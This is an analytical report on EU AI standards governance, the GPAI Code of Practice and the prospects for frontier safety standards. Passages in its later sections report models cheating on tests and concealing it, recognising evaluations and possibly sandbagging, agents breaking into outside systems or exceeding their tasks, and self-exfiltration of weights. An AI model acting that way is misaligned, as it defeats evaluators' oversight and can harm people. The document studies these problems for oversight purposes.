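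In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards were part of EU law and people must have free access to the law. It decided the case under the EU's regulation on public access to documents, which covers documents that EU institutions hold. Nobody can therefore use the regulation to demand documents directly from CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations.

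| Document | *James Elliott* (2016) | *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cited in the Official Journal | Part of EU law | The Commission must disclose it |
| Draft | The Commission must check the final one | No right of access established |
| Minutes and agendas | No ruling | No ruling |
| Membership list | No ruling | No ruling |

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the whole process should be open because its outcome is law. The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also said it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

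The Commission's reading of the ruling is reasonable, because the Court relied on the legal effects of the standards. The Commission's claim that it must refuse access is weaker. The access regulation allows a public interest to outweigh commercial harm, and the standards' effect on fundamental rights is an obvious candidate. The commercial harm also depends on the document. National bodies sell standards, so a free copy of a late draft could cost them a sale. A list of meeting attendees would hardly affect sales, so data protection is a better reason for withholding names.

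The Commission's interpretation is that it has had to disclose EN 18286 on request since the standard was cited in the Official Journal. This helps companies that want to read the rules for free, but it is less useful to researchers because the final text doesn't show which proposals the working group rejected.

### The Ombudsman's case

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts several of the main AI Act standards. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. In August the Commission answered that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes "directly" and held nothing that showed affiliations. The Observatory never asked the Commission to review that answer.

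The complaint, case 1974/2025/MIK, made four demands:

- the Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards
- consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups should be public
- the Commission should do more to balance the interests represented

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. Anjinho pointed out that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory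 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that this quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in a letter of 30 April (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but that important transparency issues remained. She noted that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness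 and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

Five AI Office officials and a few colleagues elsewhere in the Commission can open JTC 21's folders on the platform, where the committee uploads its minutes. The access regulation could apply to those minutes if the Commission "holds" any document its staff can open. If holding a document requires having its own copy, the Commission can avoid most requests by leaving the papers on the platform.

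Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to be more transparent.

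The European Ombudsman also made "a series of suggestions" on how to do this, which the summary does not list. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, so the decision does not oblige anyone to publish JTC 21's minutes or membership.

The Commission has some ways to press for disclosure. Its 2025 standardisation request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped different groups take part. In a future request, the Commission could ask them to include a public list of participating organisations in these reports. It also helps fund the standards bodies, so it could try to attach similar conditions to the money.

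### Would the rules for expert groups work?

Corporate Europe Observatory took the Commission's expert groups as its model. These groups help the Commission prepare policies and legislative proposals, and follow rules on balance, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission's main objection is that the conflict-of-interest rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

However, this objection does not address most of the complaint, because none of the four demands would bar a company's engineer for having a conflict of interest. On disclosure, the Commission said that the impact on CEN and CENELEC's business model "would have to be assessed", and that private organisations decide their own procedures. The possible impact is a reason to do the assessment, and the organisations' private status is a less persuasive argument when their texts can become part of EU law.

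Some of the demands would also be much harder to meet, or do more harm, than others. Publishing employers' names would require little more than the experts' consent. Naming clients would be harder, because some consultants have promised confidentiality and might leave. Public minutes could make experts less willing to concede a point, although the committee could publish its decisions without attributing remarks to individuals. Publishing every working draft would probably reduce sales the most.

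A rule on balanced membership would be the hardest to apply. JTC 21 can't appoint academics who have no paid time to attend, and turning away company experts to improve the proportions would slow drafts that are already late. More money for underrepresented groups would improve the balance without excluding anyone.

Even full disclosure of employers wouldn't show people studying public research who funded the work. If a list gives "Trinity College Dublin" as the employer, the money could have come from a Horizon grant, a StandICT.eu fellowship or the university itself. The list would need a field for the funding source, which researchers are used to giving in their papers.

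### The checks that exist

The safeguards the Commission relies on mostly test whether a standard fits the law. They can catch a bad text even if nobody knows who wrote it, but they don't help outsiders identify the author.

Commission officials do much of this checking while experts are still writing. They attend the committee, its working groups and three other groups that deal with strategy, inclusiveness and consistency between the standards. This is meant to keep the Commission from having to reject finished standards or send them back for revision, as often happened when it relied on outside consultants for assessments.

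In February 2025, officials from three units of the digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts, partly as a rehearsal for the final assessments. They applied the checklist they planned to use in those assessments and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the links between standards, and the scope of each standard. The links matter because a change to one standard could affect another. For example, the draft of EN 18286 took its definition of risk from the unfinished standard on risk management.

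In its public reply, the Commission named these types of problem but not the drafts that had them, so an outsider can't tell whether a later change came from a researcher, a company or a Commission official's comment. A working group finds it hard to ignore comments from the people who will decide whether to cite its text.

The public enquiry gives everyone else a chance to object. It also gives outsiders a dated text to compare with the final standard, though this shows only what changed after the enquiry. Under the October 2025 fast-track measures, some comments may not be addressed until the next version.

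The last check is a formal objection after the standard has been cited. A university or campaign group can't file one and would have to persuade a government or the European Parliament to do so. The only ground for objecting is that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover, and a standard written mostly by one company could still meet them.

The Commission says it improved its procedures after *James Elliott*. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for the officials who assess standards, and moved references to standards into the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It also lists its handbook on standardisation as an improvement, although the handbook dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

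### The proposed regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission announced its proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It had already evaluated the old law and held a public consultation in autumn 2025 (European Economic and Social Committee, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework*, 2026). Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, says one reason for the reform is uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

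The most relevant change is a duty to publish a list of all stakeholders who took part in developing each standard. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies, explains that this duty would apply to CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and any other standards organisation the Commission designates.

Such a list would largely meet the complaint's first demand. If it named organisations, outsiders would not have to search LinkedIn to count the companies and universities that worked on a standard. It would still show only who took part, not whose wording the committee accepted.

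The proposal would also create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness. Researchers could then compare final texts with project reports at no cost.

The Commission also wants to let companies use "interim deliverables" to help show that they comply with the law while the full standard is still in development. This could reopen the argument about drafts, because if companies can use an unfinished text in this way, it is harder to maintain that the public has no claim to see it.

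Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. JTC 21 will probably finish many of its AI Act standards before any new regulation applies, so the public may never get an official list of the people who wrote them.

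## Who is setting safety rules for frontier models?

The EU's most detailed safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice. Nine experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote its safety chapter in about nine months, outside the standards committees. The companies that provide these models still choose many of the limits the models must meet. Standards bodies have begun some related work, mostly on generative AI as a whole, but little of it is visibly linked to public research funding.

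### The missing request

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay" and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators therefore expected standards for these models, but seem to have left the Commission some choice about when to request them. On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament's research service reported that the Commission had not yet requested them, and there is no sign of a request since then.

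*EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was deliberately delaying the standards so that it could test the Code first and use the feedback to prepare them. Companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. That date looks realistic, because 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and its citation of EN 18286. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in June 2030.

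JTC 21's current drafts cover AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, so they don't fill the gap. The Code covers the underlying models, whatever people build with them. In slides for a Danish event, Hallensleben (2025) called the committee's standards "currently distinct from the Code of Practice". The European Commission describes codes of practice as similar to harmonised standards, since both are practical tools for complying with the Act, but acknowledges that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

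### What a provider has to do

The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The chapter's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

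Companies that sign the chapter make ten commitments. They start by writing a framework that explains how they will assess and reduce risks and who is responsible. For each model, they must then examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions

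The company develops scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The testing must include open-ended attempts to find unexpected behaviour.

The company also defines risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. It might, for example, set one cyberattack tier at finding flaws in poorly protected software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It has to describe the safeguards each tier would need and allow a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

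The Code sets no general limit on acceptable risk. Each company chooses its own criteria and justifies them, much as under JTC 21's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228. A company can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. The Code is more specific about security, requiring companies to protect their models at least against attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

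A company that releases a new model on 1 June must have confirmed its framework by 18 May, and must normally send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. If the model is one of the company's most capable, the company must usually send an update by 1 December.

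In the report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also has to include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so the AI Office can look at some of the model's raw answers as well as the company's summary.

Companies have much less time to report serious incidents. They must send a first report within two days if their model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days if it led to a death. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A serious cybersecurity breach could include a model copying its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of the company's storage.

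University researchers can take part without joining a committee. A provider must give enough independent evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. The provider normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code also contains ideas from alignment research that are hard to find in the high-risk standards. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it. It lists power-seeking and resistance to goal changes as possible sources of risk. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, while the Commission told JTC 21 that the term need not include experimental research. A new test for deception could therefore matter under the Code before most people in the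 field have adopted it.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The AI Office set up four working groups, three of them on systemic risk. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, nearly 1,000 participants, including many professional organisations, attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Providers of general-purpose models had a separate workshop that October. The chairs and vice-chairs used the results of this workshop and a wider consultation for the first draft of the Code of Practice, published on 14 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

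The cover of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine people who led the three groups on systemic risk. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The nine describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, so the chapter is not purely academic work.

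The drafters had little time to deal with comments on the first draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details. Participants could comment until 15 January 2025. The drafters made larger changes that March and streamlined the text. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits feedback with "substantial changes". The final version came out on 10 July, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

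All three drafts are public, so anyone can compare them with the final text. This makes the Code much easier to study than a JTC 21 standard, whose working drafts are confidential. But the drafts alone don't show whose comments caused a change, such as which company got a requirement weakened or which researcher got one strengthened.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta and three major Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are not on the list.

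Fewer companies need the safety chapter than have signed. The signatories include several smaller developers that probably don't have a model with systemic risk. They can still apply the chapter to their models, but the Act doesn't require it.

### Comparing the Code with a standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the best comparison because it is the only harmonised standard under the AI Act so far.

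| | Safety chapter of the Code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About nine months to draft | 41 months from first request to citation |
| Authors | Nine named experts chosen by the AI Office | A working group whose members' names are not public |
| Drafts open to outsiders | Three | The public enquiry draft |
| Right to comment | Registered participants and observers | Anyone, through a national standards body |
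| Approval | Commission and AI Board | National bodies, then the Commission |
| Legal effect | Helps to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |

The comparison on speed is a little unfair to JTC 21. Its members were working on standards for ten subjects at once, and CEN and CENELEC had to organise national votes. The Code's chairs needed comments from many people but did not need them to agree formally, so they could settle an argument by choosing the wording themselves. A working group might return to the same argument for months.

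The AI Office could also choose chairs for their knowledge of the subject. JTC 21 depends on whoever the national bodies appoint, and Commission officials have complained that it lacks technical expertise. But many of the people with direct experience of frontier models work for the companies that build them, so drafters in both processes need those companies' help.

Writing the Code quickly made the process less legitimate. Nobody elected the nine experts, and the countries that vote on European standards did not vote on each chapter in a similar way. The AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as adequate after the experts had finished it. Public drafts and named authors partly make up for this, but they give outsiders no power over the result.

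Companies keep some power over future versions of the Code. The European Commission says the AI Office will review it at least every two years, but an updated version will apply only to companies that sign it. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office therefore has a reason to avoid changes that several major companies would reject, even if researchers supported them.

The Commission mainly checks that companies following the Code keep their commitments. Other companies must explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information. Signatories therefore have an advantage, but it is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

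The difference became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The Office can also run its own tests and request corrective measures.

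Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that access to this information won't be enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies which to make.

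Part of this criticism seems too strong, because the Code already requires companies to justify their risk criteria to the AI Office and keep records of key decisions. But companies only have to publish summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Their tiers may also be hard to compare. If two companies' models do equally well on a test of hacking skills, one company could place its model in a tier that requires strong safeguards and the other could place its model in a tier that doesn't. A common standard could define the tiers, but a committee would have to agree on them.

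### Formal standards now in development

Portail Qualité's July 2026 list of major JTC 21 projects includes none on general-purpose models. SC 42 has more relevant work, but none of it is specifically about systemic risk. The table shows the main projects.

| Project | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that answers text with text | Registered project with a working draft, June 2026 |
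| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for reporting AI incidents | Registered project with a working draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on risks in generative AI | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Quality of generative AI's output data | In development, July 2026 |
| ETSI TR 104 065 | Gaps between the AI Act and ETSI's work plan | Published, May 2025 |

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is probably the most relevant standard for frontier safety. According to ISO, it will cover how to assess the quality and safety of AI systems, including through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and how to interpret and document the results. InDiplomacy (2026) reported it as a new proposal from Singapore in April 2026, when Singapore hosted the plenary of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. But according to DIN, the project began in September 2025.

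The planned scope leaves out much of what worries frontier safety researchers. It covers systems that take in text and produce text, while the Code's list of risk sources includes models that use tools, work autonomously or control physical systems. Red-teaming a chatbot might reveal that it gives dangerous advice, but not what the same model would do after several hours with access to a company's network.

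The Code specifies what an incident report must contain but not a common data format. ISO's incident project, 25870, could be useful in a more modest way by supplying one. If companies recorded incidents the same way, regulators could compare them more easily and notice when several models had failed for the same reason.

The project on risks in generative AI began earlier, with SC 42 opening the ballot on it in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. The planned text covers sources of risk, the people who face them and possible controls throughout a system's life. It is guidance and sets no fixed requirements, so a company could follow only the parts it liked.

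ETSI has a committee on securing AI. In a technical report, ETSI (2025) compared the AI Act with its own planned work to identify gaps. There is no known ETSI project specifically on general-purpose models.

The Code could make some of these international texts useful sooner than JTC 21 could. Its introduction says that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same matters. If the AI Office accepted ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 for part of a company's testing, the company could use it without waiting for European adoption and a citation in the Official Journal.

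Research can enter the Code even more directly. Companies must explain how far their security measures match international standards or other guidance. The Code, which is the EU's main compliance tool for frontier models, cites a report on securing model weights from RAND, an American research organisation, as an example. No standards committee had voted on the report, and companies don't have to follow it.

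### Safety organisations in the committees

SaferAI, a French AI safety non-profit, has the clearest role. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 and helps lead JTC 21's work on risk management, according to the AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. The first is SC 42's most relevant project, and the second includes one of the central drafts for high-risk AI.

This is strong evidence of participation, but there is little public evidence so far of what Gealy has changed. The draft risk management standard still has no clause headed "deception" or "loss of control", and other members would have to agree to add one. An editor may have more freedom in the SC 42 project because it is newer and does not have to match the AI Act.

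The AI Standards Lab, another group that works on AI safety standards, also explains the process to outsiders. Koen Holtman of the Lab and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, updated the Institute's guide, *Standard Setting*, in 2025. It describes who takes part and the steps from a request to a cited standard. The guide could save a safety researcher some time, but it isn't evidence that any standard includes the Lab's ideas.

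It is unclear who pays for the standards work of SaferAI or the AI Standards Lab, so their participation can't be counted as an effect of public research funding, although some public money may be involved.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs a set of safety tests called AILuminate and is contributing its experience to SC 42's work on benchmarks and red teaming. It is also helping with ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation with a working benchmark has an advantage over a research project that is still designing one, because a committee can examine how the benchmark performs in practice. Such an organisation also has a reason to prefer standards that suit its own tests.

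### Where the public money goes

The clearest example of public funding for AI standards is for high-risk systems. The European Commission has given CEN-CENELEC several grants to develop harmonised standards for the AI Act. Such grants can pay for secretariat work, or for outside experts when a committee lacks technical knowledge or some interests are poorly represented. The stated outputs of these grants include standards, but none for frontier models.

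The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, is research on how to apply the Code's commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. The Code divides this work into four responsibilities: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. For its structure to be presumed good enough, a large company must, among other things, give the supporting and monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

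The report combines legal analysis with good practice from other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities. A standards committee could later reuse the checklist, but creating a standard is not one of the report's stated aims. The EU's publications office lists only the Commission's digital department as the author, so the catalogue entry doesn't show whether officials, academics or contractors wrote the report.

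Horizon Europe also pays for AI research, but it is unclear how much of this money goes to the safety of general-purpose models, or whether any of the funded projects has committed to producing a standard. Even if one has, its consortium would have no Commission request to work towards, so it would have to propose its own standards project, contribute to SC 42 or try to influence the next version of the Code.

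Government AI safety and security institutes are another possible source of research. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries in which they could work on standards: the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group centred on the United States and China, and a group as broad as SC 42. It rates the Seoul group highly for expertise and speed of response, but poorly for legitimacy. The Code involves a similar trade-off, since a small group of experts finished it quickly but had no mandate from a vote.

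The institutes can also influence companies without a standard. When the Code's signatories list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. If an institute found a new way for models to evade oversight, the AI Office could bring the finding into companies' risk assessments long before SC 42 could publish a standard.

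The drafters of the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's AI safety unit to 100 people to give it more in-house expertise. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from leading AI companies despite having no regulation to enforce. More staff would help the AI Office judge companies' reports, but would not necessarily produce standards.

Of the publicly funded efforts, NIST's zero drafts in the United States are the most explicitly intended to become standards, but the only full draft so far is not about testing models for dangerous abilities.

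## Could funded research supply standards for frontier model safety?

Funded research could probably supply parts of a safety standard for frontier models, such as test methods, report templates and data formats. It can't supply the limit on acceptable risk, because that depends on how much danger people will tolerate. Incident reporting looks closest to ready of the three most likely subjects for a standard. A growing body of research supports tests of dangerous capabilities, but models can often detect that they are being tested.

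### What a safety standard needs from science

For companies to follow a safety standard and auditors to check compliance, the standard needs an agreed definition of its subject, a test that others can repeat, a threshold for passing, and a way to audit the result.

Even "frontier model" is hard to define. A broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Capabilities are even harder to define, because a phrase like "helping with a cyberattack" could mean explaining a known software flaw or breaking into a network unaided.

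Bisconti and Galisai would define repeatability as stable measurements under controlled variation. Laboratories would rerun a test with different random seeds and hardware and report how much the results varied. Repeatability can't mean identical outputs, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 15 out of 50, or 30%. If the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%, so the test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. With 500 tasks and the same score, the interval narrows to between 26% and 34%.

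The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model. A threshold means little unless the standard also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

For thresholds, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, each with safeguards chosen in advance. Companies already set their own capability thresholds. Twelve had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used such thresholds. Researchers can help set thresholds by estimating how much harm a capability might cause, but those estimates can't determine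 how much harm a society should accept.

Auditors need good records and enough access to check them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, calls high-quality reporting a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need to examine a model's internals. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as a qualified auditor.

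### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Frontier capability assessments try to determine whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described companies' methods for these assessments, but calls its report a "snapshot" of a rapidly advancing science (Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*).

Governments have begun to agree on how to run some of the tests. In July 2026, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and settings, run each question several times, and check automated marking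 against human judgement. A standards committee could probably adopt much of this advice.

Evaluators should also adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the questions for the final run. A set of 50 hacking tasks would then leave only 10 to 15, far too few to tell whether a model is near a threshold. Writing larger sets is slow and expensive, so it suits a public grant.

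However, the guidance leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no thresholds. An evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own.

Models can also undermine the tests by cheating. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found it in all of them. Most of the models did not acknowledge what they had done. Evaluators can reduce cheating by cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts for shortcuts.

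Models that recognise a test and behave differently because of it are harder to deal with. In UK government testing, one model correctly identified about four in five evaluations as tests, more than its predecessor had, but its output seldom revealed this (IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*). If a model deliberately fails the hacking tasks, adding 450 more tasks makes the estimate of its ability more precise but still too low. The Network considers how to measure unspoken test awareness an open research problem.

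NIST's outline for one of its two pilot drafts, *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are immature. That seems the right choice for now, since the general procedure is ready for a standard but passing a particular test is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of release or use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. An AI company might claim that its model can't help a beginner attack a power grid, support this with test results, and add that its filters would block such requests anyway. An assessor could challenge each step, for example by asking whether the model recognised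 that it was being tested.

Safety cases are already a subject of publicly funded research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, re-examines their foundations for frontier AI. The paper comes from a University of York doctoral centre supported by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. Industry is interested too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft.

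A standard could specify the format of safety arguments fairly soon. Bisconti and Galisai argue that these arguments need a template and a shared vocabulary so that assessors can understand and challenge the logic. A standard format would not improve the evidence, and "safe enough" would still need a definition.

It is also unclear whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on the same case. A consortium could test this without access to any frontier model by writing several realistic cases, hiding known flaws in them, and counting how many each assessor found. If good assessors regularly missed half of the flaws, a standard based on assessors' approval would be premature.

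### Incident reporting

An incident standard needs to define an incident and specify what a report contains, who receives it and how soon. Writing one doesn't require predicting what a model will do. SC 42 is already working on a data format, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common reporting protocols.

The definition needs to cover incidents that happen before a model's release, because one limited to products on sale would miss two cases reported in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their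 task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened security before resuming most of its work. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count near misses, such as when an agent tries to reach an outside server but a firewall blocks it.

A committee could agree more easily on when companies must report an incident than on what counts as safe. It could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, without settling how often such access is acceptable. The audit is the weak point, because nobody can check an incident that the company never logged. Bisconti and Galisai suggest logs that reveal tampering and record which tools a model used, the settings it chose and the results.

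Incident reports could also help governments write later rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's frontier AI law relies on this idea. But regulators shouldn't rank companies by the number of incidents they report, since companies that monitor their models closely will find more.

| Requirement | Capability tests | Safety cases | Incident reporting |
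|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Partly | Yes, in outline | Partly; near misses are difficult |
| Repeatable test | For some automated tests, unless the model recognises them | Not yet shown | People would need to classify the same event in the same way |
| Threshold | Companies choose | "Safe enough" is undefined | Possible for reporting, but not for safety |
| Audit | Needs access to the model | Needs skilled assessors | Needs complete logs |

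### What 50 standards experts told Oxford researchers

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They chose people with different interests, including people who write formal standards, members of rival business consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. Their case study was fairness in large language models, the kind behind chatbots. They don't claim that this case represents every issue, and a sample chosen this way can't show how common each opinion is.

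Interviewees credited the international standards bodies with a strong reputation, robust procedures, broad representation and a record of influential standards. SC 42 had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had worked in.

They also said that few companies had adopted the international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, and that people felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from consortia and safety institutes. Developing an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and one participant thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months just to feel comfortable taking part. Efforts to include more people had sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

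Disagreements over values are hard to settle internationally. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for one group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to use a standard based on this rule.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems that general procedures can address. Safety institutes and business consortia would write the detailed, fast-changing specifications in partnership with the standards bodies. The researchers found that the standards bodies' links with the institutes appeared weak. Several interviewees wanted small, focused and continued grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries.

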